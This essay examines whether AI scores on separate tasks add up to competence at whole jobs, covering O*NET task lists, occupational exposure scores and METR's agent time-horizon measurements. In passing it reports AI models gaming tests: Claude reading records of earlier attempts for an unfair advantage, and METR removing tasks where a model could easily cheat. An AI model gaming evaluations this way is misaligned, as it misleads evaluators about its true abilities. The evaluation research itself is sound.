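# Does competence on isolated tasks add up to competence at whole jobs?

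## Jobs, tasks and the assumption that work can be divided

Studies of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do at work mostly examine tasks, because a whole job is too long and too varied to test directly. Economists list the tasks in an occupation and estimate what share of them AI could do or speed up. AI developers and the institutes that test their models write a collection of separate tasks, run a model on each, and report the percentage it completes. Readers then use both kinds of figure to draw conclusions about whole jobs, such as whether AI could replace a paralegal or carry out months of research without help. Those conclusions depend on the decomposition assumption, which holds that one can measure competence at a job by splitting it into tasks, scoring each task alone, and adding up the scores. Employment forecasts depend on it too, as do some of the tests that developers use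 to judge whether a model has become dangerous.

A task is a unit of work with its own instructions and a result that someone can judge separately. A job is the whole set of duties that an employer hires one person to carry out, including choosing the tasks, putting them in order and joining them up. For a receptionist, booking an appointment is a task. The caller wants Thursday, the calendar has a gap, and anyone can check afterwards whether the entry is right. The job also includes noticing that the phone is ringing while a courier waits for a signature and an angry visitor stands at the desk, and deciding whom to deal with first.

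### Lists of tasks and tests of agents

The usual source for lists of tasks is O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 short task statements. According to the database's *What's New?* page, people who do the work and experts on each occupation supply the data. In one 2024 version, the profile of receptionists lists 19 tasks, including answering the switchboard, greeting visitors, taking payments, resolving complaints, sorting the mail and looking after the lobby plants.

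An occupation, though, is broader than a job. The database's 923 fully described occupations cover more than 55,000 jobs, or about 60 each, so every profile is a composite. The profile for receptionists combines greeters, schedulers and medical receptionists, and its task list includes both quoting rates for insurance policies and leading tours of historic sites, though few receptionists can do both in a normal week.

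An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools and takes many actions in a row towards a goal. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop in which it picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out.

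Such a test has four parts: instructions, tools, a scaffold and a scorer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a small example from computer security in the documentation for its testing software. The instructions are to explore a computer system and find a "flag", a hidden piece of text. The tools are a command line and a to-do list. The scaffold runs the loop and allows three attempts, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag. The test runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent's commands cannot affect anything outside it. AISI helped the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation and the research groups METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandbox tools.

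The format works best with self-contained tasks that have clear outcomes. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that every attempt should start from a clean environment. In some of the company's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record that earlier attempts had left behind. Designers are right to prevent this in a test, but reading earlier records can be part of doing a job well, as when a receptionist reads yesterday's messages before answering the phone.

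The score for a single task can also be wrong before scores are combined. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the scorer rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied by chance and could not be reproduced exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

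### Three claims in one assumption

The decomposition assumption combines three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. Coverage: the task list covers the job.
2. Independence: a worker can do each task, and someone can judge it, without the others.
3. Addition: the whole job is a weighted sum of its tasks.

Coverage fails when a job includes work that is missing from its task list. The receptionist's profile mentions planning, prioritising and coordinating, but it puts them under general "work activities", outside the 19 tasks. A score that uses only the task list gives these activities no weight, although 88% of the receptionists surveyed said that they make decisions every day. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), is the most widely cited attempt to score US occupations this way. They doubt that occupations break down entirely into tasks, and they suspect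 that the method may leave out skills that competent work tacitly requires. If the breakdown misrepresents how people work, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the AI company Cohere by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), describes the missing part as "the connective tissue between items".

The task lists also have more mundane gaps. Since release 29.0, the O*NET database has kept a task on an occupation's list only if the task's relevance rating reaches 25%, up from 10%, according to O*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Besides the 80 occupations with new ratings in that release, the change affected 466 task statements in 228 others. Dropping a marginal duty hardly changes a total, but it may matter a good deal to the employer if the duty is something such as evacuating the building in a fire.

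Tasks are not independent when one supplies the materials for another. Receptionists forward calls by checking a record of who is in the building, which they keep themselves. Someone testing call-forwarding alone would provide an accurate record, making the task easier than it is on the job. Eloundou and colleagues note more generally that later tasks can depend on the completion of earlier ones. Tasks are also hard to judge in isolation, since how well a receptionist resolved a complaint may only become clear later, from whether the customer comes back.

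In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue that dependence between tasks can leave a job more exposed to AI than its score suggests. They point out that earlier measures implicitly treat every task as one that AI can complete on its own, with a human left to coordinate. An agent that receives a goal and plans its own steps could take over the coordination as well, which would put well-defined digital jobs at greater risk. Their own scores are weak evidence for this. They estimate how far an agent could handle each task within its workflow mainly by searching the task statements for words such as "negotiate", and they concede that the search misses tasks that are interpersonal in substance but not in wording. The resulting factor also cannot exceed the value that earlier measures assumed, so it can only lower a score. But the argument does not depend on the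 scores, because two tasks that depend on each other may well be easier for one worker, human or machine, to do together than for two workers to do separately.

Competence at individual tasks does not add up to competence at the whole job when success at one task cannot make up for failure at another. Prompt and friendly reminders, for example, are useless if they send patients to appointments that do not exist, whereas sorted mail is still useful even if the plants are dying.

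### A job of ten tasks

The weighted sum itself is short. For a job with *n* tasks, the score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is AI's score on task i, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and wᵢ is the weight of that task. The weights add up to 1. Researchers choose them in different ways. Eloundou and colleagues count an occupation's "core" tasks twice as heavily as its "supplemental" ones. Gupta and Kumar multiply each task's importance by its relevance, using figures of the kind that O*NET's *Task Ratings* file provides for 894 occupations.

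A hypothetical job has ten tasks, each of which takes four hours of a forty-hour week. AI does nine of them perfectly and cannot do the tenth at all. Each task has a weight of 0.1, so the score is 9 × 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, meaning that AI can do 90% of the job.

An AI that can do nine of a job's ten tasks scores 90% whatever the tenth task is, but whether it could hold the job depends on that task. If the tenth task is tidying the lobby, the employer can give it to the cleaners and leave the rest to the AI. If it is deciding each morning which of the other nine need doing, and for whom, the AI cannot start any of them without a person. If it is calming upset visitors, who turn up without warning 24 times a week and take ten minutes each, the work takes four hours, but somebody has to be within reach for all forty hours of the working week.

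Better weights do not fix this. If the tenth task is core, the other nine are supplemental, and core tasks count double, the score falls to 9/11, or 82%. If the nine are core and the tenth is supplemental, the score is 18/19, or 95%. The score should be zero if the job cannot be done without the tenth task, but the formula gives zero only if that task has all the weight. The other nine would then have no weight, even though the job needs them too.

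Adding up task scores can also make AI look less able to take over a job than it is. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call it a fallacy to suppose that a computer must reproduce everything a person does in order to take over the person's work. They observe that cash machines replaced many of the functions of bank tellers, even though the machines could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. Some of what a worker does turns out to be unnecessary, and an employer may find that out only after removing it. An AI that scores 90% on a job's tasks may therefore be unable to hold the job or already able to hold it.

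### Where the assumption came from

The same 2003 paper is the economic source of the task view. Economists already knew that industries and firms which adopted computers also employed more graduates, and they called this skill-biased technical change. Autor and his co-authors objected that this term named the pattern without explaining it. They proposed taking a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks and asking which ones a computer could perform. They concluded that computers could perform routine tasks, meaning those a machine can carry out by following explicit programmed rules. They argued that computers would replace people in these tasks and make the remaining work, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading others, more valuable.

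The data for testing this already existed. Since 1939 the Labor Department had published the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET, to help employment offices place people in work. The department's examiners rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. Autor and colleagues matched these ratings to four decades of census and survey records. If two industries had differed by ten percentage points in the routine share of their tasks in 1960, their model predicted a gap of about 13 points in computer use at work by 1997. The relation was solid, but routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. The shift in tasks could account for 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes inside occupations whose names had stayed the same, which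 is a concern for anyone who scores jobs against a fixed list of tasks.

The paper models routine and nonroutine work as complements, so that more of one raises the value of the other. It does not claim that a job is the sum of its tasks. Later researchers adopted its unit of analysis, the task, with good reason. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, in *Tasks at Work* (2026), recall that the early literature on wage inequality assumed that every technology only makes workers or machines more productive. A task-based model can also represent a machine taking over work from a person.

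AI evaluators chose tasks for practical reasons. A program can score thousands of attempts and repeat the exercise whenever the model changes, while Anthropic describes structured studies with human raters as relatively expensive, slow and hard to run often. Nobody can automatically score three years of employment. In both fields, researchers chose tasks largely because they could list, time and score them cheaply. That is a sensible reason to begin with tasks, but it isn't evidence that competence on tasks adds up to competence at jobs. Nurski (2024) similarly argues in *AI at work* that the task view of labour markets is a good starting point but not sufficient, because jobs, processes and organisations all lie between a task and its effect on workers.

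Researchers hold roughly three views on how much this matters. The first is that tasks add up well enough to be useful. Exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, rest on this view. The second is that the tasks tested have been too short, and that evaluators should track an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which they predict the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Longer tasks also test whether the agent can plan and combine the steps. The third view is that a job's tasks depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a model in which the qualities of tasks multiply. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), firms bundle steps into jobs by weighing the gains from specialisation against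 the costs of coordination. Much of the dispute is about questions that evidence can settle: whether errors build up over long work, how much of a job depends on context, colleagues and judgment that tests leave out, how well agents do when given a whole project, and whether firms need AI to do the whole job before they change whom they employ.

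## The case for adding up tasks: scoring occupations for exposure to AI

The main argument for exposure scores is that researchers can compute them before a technology has had any visible effect on employment. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had not yet changed the work of paralegals, so nobody could study its effects there. Eloundou and colleagues could still go through the task lists of about a thousand occupations and estimate where a language model would save time.

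Working from tasks also lets critics check an estimate in detail. If an economist calculates from a list of scored tasks that accounting is 60% automatable, a sceptic can change the score for advising clients and see how much the total moves, rather than only agreeing or disagreeing with the 60%.

Adding up task scores doesn't have to be as accurate for ranking occupations as it does for measuring each one. The score for survey researchers could describe their job poorly and still correctly place them above roofers' helpers, for whom Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks. Economic models also need inputs of this kind. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the US economy in 2030, treats every job as a bundle of tasks, some of which AI automates, some it helps with and some it leaves unchanged.

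### How to score an occupation

Eloundou and colleagues started from 19,265 O*NET tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader descriptions that several tasks can share. For each item, a rater imagines a worker of average expertise with a laptop and a language model, and judges whether the model would at least halve the time needed without loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The imagined model is weak by current standards, since it can take in only about 2,000 words and lacks facts from the past year unless the user supplies them.

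The rater gives each item a label, and the researchers turn the labels into three scores, called alpha, beta and zeta:

| Label | The rater's judgment | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | A chat window alone would halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | Extra software built on the model could halve the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

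Raters also had a label, E3, for tasks that need a system able to read or make images, but the researchers merged it with E2. Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. Beta, the score behind the best-known results, counts an E2 task as half because somebody still has to build the software and fit it into the work.

Some of the labels are generous. Prescribing antihistamines is labeled E2 in the instructions to raters, although a human must make the final decision, according to the explanation given there. Negotiating a contract is also labeled E2, on the grounds that both parties could write down their positions and let a model settle the dispute.

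Survey researchers make a good worked example, since human raters placed them near the top. With all tasks weighted equally, their alpha is 75.0% and their beta 84.4%. A list of sixteen tasks fits those figures if twelve are E1, three are E2 and one is E0:

α = 12/16 = 75.0%

β = (12 + 0.5 × 3)/16 = 84.4%

ζ = (12 + 3)/16 = 93.8%

Giving core tasks double weight does not necessarily change the score much. If the three E2 tasks were supplemental and the other thirteen core, beta would be (24 + 1.5)/29, or 87.9%.

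The 84.4% score reflects how many of the job's tasks AI could speed up, not how much of the job it could take over. If the sixteen tasks take equally long, and a model exactly halves the time for each exposed one, a chat window saves 37.5% of the working week. Adding the extra software brings the saving to 47%, so the employer would still need more than half of the survey researcher's hours. The true saving could be larger, because halving the time is only the minimum for a task to count, but we can't work out how much larger from the score.

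Beta averaged 30% across all occupations when people rated the tasks and 34% when GPT-4 did. Eloundou and colleagues derived their most quoted result from the beta scores, that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

The human raters were the authors and contractors who had experience of reviewing OpenAI's models. They and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each side marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, so two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22, and the published figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 label to about one in three of the tasks that the humans had labelled E1. On the looser question of whether a task was exposed at all, the correlation was 0.65.

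Agreement is higher still for whole occupations, where some of the misjudgments cancel out. This favours adding up, because an average of sixteen unreliable ratings can be more reliable than any one of them. But averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions. GPT-4 gave mathematicians an alpha of 100%, while the human raters gave them no more than 67%, and averaging over mathematicians' tasks can't settle which was right.

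### Why the unit of analysis changed the answer

Ten years earlier, the best-known estimate had scored whole occupations instead of their tasks. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne concluded that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) describes their method. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning experts, read O*NET job descriptions and labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about as automatable or not. A statistical classifier then estimated the probability of automation for the rest of the 702 occupations, using nine characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and the need to persuade people.

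Brandes and Wattenhofer tried to break Frey and Osborne's probability for each job down into probabilities for its tasks. They estimated how much of a job each task takes up from O*NET data on how often workers do it. They then searched for task probabilities that would add up to the job's figure while giving similar tasks similar probabilities. For judges, whose job had a probability of 40%, the results treated writing decisions on cases as fully automatable and reading the pleadings as not automatable at all. Compensation and benefits managers had a probability of 96% in the original study, but similar tasks in other jobs implied 9%. For supervisors of production workers, the original figure was 1.6% and the implied figure was 83%, and Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the true figure was somewhere in between.

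Their own procedure is rough, so these gaps do not prove that Frey and Osborne were wrong about any particular job. The gaps do show that a probability for a whole occupation is of little use to a reader, since nobody could have noticed the problem with benefits managers without looking at the individual tasks.

In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017) and related work, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn worked from tasks and allowed for people in the same occupation having different ones. They got a very different total, which Gupta and Kumar put at 9–14% of jobs at high risk across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

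The choice of unit alone can change a result this much. Suppose an occupation consists of 100 bookkeepers. Forty of them spend 90% of their time on work that a machine could do, and the other sixty, who also deal with clients, spend 60%. The average is 72%. If the threshold for "at risk" is 70%, all 100 bookkeepers count as at risk when the occupation is scored as a whole, but only 40 do when each worker is scored separately, even though the technology is the same.

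Scoring workers individually can also raise the total. With thirty bookkeepers in the first group and seventy in the second, the average falls to 69%, so scoring the occupation as a whole adds nobody to the total, while scoring each worker adds thirty. Arntz and her co-authors found a large drop because many people in supposedly automatable occupations also did things that machines did badly, such as working face to face with others.

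Task-based scores still depend on cut-offs. Gupta and Kumar, whose score also includes a forecast of how fast firms adopt AI, project that 93.2% of the 236 occupations they studied will pass their "moderate risk" line of 0.35 in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. Credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists, whom they single out, reach between 0.43 and 0.47, well below the 0.65 threshold for high risk. The 93.2% figure alone could easily mislead a reader.

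### What the scores look like in 2026

The most complete recent figure comes from Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which covers robots (machines that sense and act) as well as the language models of earlier studies. Weighted by working time, about 80% of US job tasks are exposed to language models or robots. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. Physical tasks make up 34% of all working hours, and robots can do about three-quarters of them, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work score high, while nursing and general repair score low.

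The same study finds robots cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that the forecast assumes prices fall about 3% a year, or roughly 70% over the forty years. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, the same reduction would take about twelve years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate, though the current 0.3% figure does not.

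An example that 최 reports explains part of the gap. A robot with a camera and AI can weld, but also automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as paying a person. An employer who automates only the welding still needs a person to do the rest.

Costs and equipment also differ from country to country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge the same 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies, counting a task as exposed only if automating a meaningful part of it was economically credible there. The measure includes older software and machinery as well as AI. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. When local conditions replaced American ones, 43.2% of the judgments in low-income economies changed from exposed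 to unexposed, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies.

These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, used a language model to judge whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks, and it judged that AI could do about a third. Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged whether AI would halve the time a task takes, and the share of tasks that qualified ranged from about 15% to more than 50%, depending on how much extra software they allowed for. Garg and her co-authors' question would differ from both.

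The people who compute the scores are mostly careful about this. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between helping workers and replacing them, offer no timetable, and warn that a high score does not mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks. Anthropic lists capabilities, preferences and regulation, as well as price, as barriers to robots. Lund and colleagues complain that such warnings tend to get lost when policy reports reuse the 2023 scores, often years later and in other countries. In their view, policymakers can use a score to decide where to look, but not to predict what will happen there or when.

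### Weights, averages and raters

Ignoring the importance of tasks produces some strange results. Barbers came out with fairly high exposure in the 2023 scores, presumably because keeping records counts for as much as cutting hair. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge the oddity, but they also ran an analysis with O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in their findings. That is a good defence of the averages for the whole economy, where errors about different occupations can offset each other, but a much weaker defence of the score for barbers.

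Another remedy is to weight tasks by time, as Anthropic's robot study does. Brandes and Wattenhofer's estimates suggest how much this can matter. They estimate that reading pleadings and motions takes 10.1% of a judge's job and performing weddings 2.7%, while equal weights would give each of the eighteen listed tasks 5.6%. These shares are guesses, since O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. And no choice of weights, by time or otherwise, fixes the problem in the earlier example of a job with ten tasks.

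Averages also hide differences between workers, as the bookkeepers showed. An average is reasonable for comparing occupations, and nobody has surveyed every worker about 19,000 tasks, but it can't be used to count the people who will lose their jobs. Even workers with identical tasks may not be equally vulnerable. Lund and colleagues cite research by Sam Manning, who helped produce the 2023 scores, and others, who found that people in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, and so are often better placed to adapt.

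The most troubling criticism is that the human raters who labelled work activities in 2023 mostly did not know which occupations the activities belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who sends confirmation emails. A single label is bound to misrepresent at least one of these jobs. The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues accept that good labels would require people who do the work.

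The researchers partly addressed these problems by having GPT-4 rate each task together with its occupation and by collecting extra labels where disagreement was large. Lund and colleagues describe a later study by Shao and co-authors in which 1,500 workers helped to assess 844 tasks and said how much human involvement they wanted in each. This adds the missing context, but the study covers 104 occupations, and much of the appeal of exposure scores was that they covered every occupation.

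Using better models as raters has not settled the matter either. Yin and co-authors, in a 2026 experiment that Lund and colleagues also report, gave the original instructions to three newer models from different companies. The models' average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. They disagreed most about supervisors and occupations that mix mental and physical work, but their ratings were stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work. The method is therefore reliable for a recognisable part of the economy, but a spread of 3.6 is far too wide to quote a single model's average as the share of work that AI can do.

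### How well scores predict the use of AI

Even if raters agreed, they could all be making the same mistake. A better test is whether people use AI for the tasks scored as exposed. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure of "observed exposure" that combines data on how people use Claude with O*NET and the 2023 scores. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils AI Exposure Index, Putting Programmers at Highest Automation Risk* reports that language models could in theory handle 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's use covered about 33%.

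AI use is also uneven across tasks. In its January 2026 usage report, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations with Claude, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations, and most of the tasks that came up often involved coding.

The gap between 94% and 33% does not refute the scores, because they were never meant to predict how quickly people would adopt AI. The 33% also understates total AI use, since it covers only one company's product. In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, users said that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure would suggest. Still, the scores would have fit 5% or 90% equally well, so although they narrow down where people could use AI, they are little help in forecasting how much people will use it.

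In a harder test, Garg and colleagues checked whether the same activity takes a larger share of Claude use in countries where they gave it a higher score, after allowing for overall differences between countries and between activities. The standardised association was about 0.02 for individual tasks, which is close to zero. For broader work activities it was 0.19, and 0.21 when they scored how central AI was to automating the activity. This tests only differences between countries, so the scores may still distinguish exposed tasks from unexposed ones within a country. But the result fits the 2023 ratings, in which broader averages were more reliable than the noisy judgments about single tasks.

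The scores did better at predicting what firms do. Garg and colleagues fitted their predictions on some countries and tested them on a country they had left out. In 11 of 12 countries, scores adjusted for local conditions predicted how advanced firms' technology was, and did so more accurately than fixed industry scores. In 19 of 23 countries, adding the local AI score to fixed scores and measures of the country's readiness improved predictions of which firms reported using AI.

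Combining scores also seems to help. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and co-authors compared exposure measures from a decade of studies and found that they correlated only weakly, and in some cases negatively. No single measure predicted the risk of unemployment well, but a weighted combination of five did substantially better. But adding more scores of the same type may not make the predictions fully accurate, because each score rates a task in isolation, and Demirer and colleagues find that whether AI takes on a task depends partly on the tasks before and after it.

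## The case for testing ever longer tasks

Evaluators can avoid rating tasks in isolation by testing longer pieces of work. Suppose an agent receives a bug report and must find the fault, change the code, test the change and notice that it has broken something else. A single pass or fail then covers how the agent plans, orders and connects the steps as well as the steps themselves. On this view, the length of the tasks agents can complete measures their progress towards whole jobs, without the need for a theory of how tasks combine.

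The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from the non-profit METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR argued that agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with the knowledge and skill that single steps require. At the time, agents could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. Scoring each step separately would have hidden their difficulty with longer sequences.

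There is some direct evidence that longer tasks test something extra. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. A one-step task hardly tests the ability to recover from a mistake. o1 still had other weaknesses. Half of its failures came from giving up too early, and six came from poor planning or choice of tools, compared with four of GPT-4's. These are small samples, and o1 was failing at harder tasks.

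### What counts as one long task

METR wants each task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one problem each. The same goes for searching ten million words for a few facts. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

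Without this rule, an evaluator could create a task of any length by joining short ones together. But the rule also limits which jobs the measure describes. Most of a receptionist's tasks take a few minutes, so forty hours of them would probably not count as a forty-hour task. The hard part of the week is choosing between the phone, the courier and the angry visitor, however long each one takes. Task length suits programming or research better, because a single project can occupy a person for weeks.

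### How to measure a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. The 170 tasks in the original collection ranged from single steps that take a second to projects that take 30 hours. People take three seconds to pick out the only script in a list of four files, and nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. They take 56 minutes to infer the rules for converting data from one format to another and write a program that applies them, and eight hours to make software that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Kwa and his co-authors judged that the shortest tasks with economic value as standalone projects take about an hour.

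The timings came from professionals in software, machine learning and computer security with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no usable timing, a researcher or an outside expert estimates the length.

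Next, the agents try the same tasks. METR currently runs each model six times per task, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious runs by hand.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

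p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A hypothetical agent with h = 10 hours and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of two hours. The curve predicts it will succeed at 88% of one-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. This agent is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An employer who hears "ten hours" might not expect the agent to fail at one in eight one-hour tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

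A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do. Nor does a 50% success rate mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's original tests. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who used it for work of that length would therefore do better to learn which tasks suit it than to rerun it when it fails.

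The curve describes results but does not explain them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to maths puzzles, treats the logistic form as a convenience that implies nothing about how a model's reasoning breaks down. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the curves alone cannot show whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task.

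### The trend up to November 2026

The measure became famous for its growth. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

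In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. METR considers the new collection an improvement. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The drop came largely from the change in tasks, because the two estimates used mostly the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

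The first five horizons below come from that update. The last is METR's estimate from March 2026, after it corrected a fitting error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval in that row.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
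| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The model in the last row could do almost all of the test's tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

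METR responded with new measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from the news site The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

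A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. It isn't clear that the faster rate is a new acceleration, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the doubling times METR calculated in January for models since 2024 (89 days) and models since 2023 (131 days).

METR's reports on individual models now also draw on small numbers of difficult tasks. In September, METR (2026) used five to test Claude Opus 5.5. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. That judgment relied mainly on one task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. Such small numbers are probably hard to avoid, because an evaluator can use hundreds of ten-minute tasks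 but hardly hundreds that each take an expert a week.

### How far to trust the numbers

The shortage of long tasks is the main problem, and it makes the others worse. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January collection, METR had measured the length of only five by timing people; the other 26 lengths were estimates. A later METR research note compared estimates with timings for tasks that had both. It found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32.

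The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, for the same reason that the highest marks in an exam include some lucky guesses. Errors of this kind therefore do not simply cancel out. One rough correction reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though according to the note, the exact figure should not be given much weight.

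A different correction lengthens the horizons. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and in the two collections that contain the longer tasks, just 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The people who failed had spent time too, and many would have needed longer to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), accounts for the failures and finds horizons 28–47% longer.

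A few tasks can also change the result a lot. About 15% of the collection is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that the model had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's researcher suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

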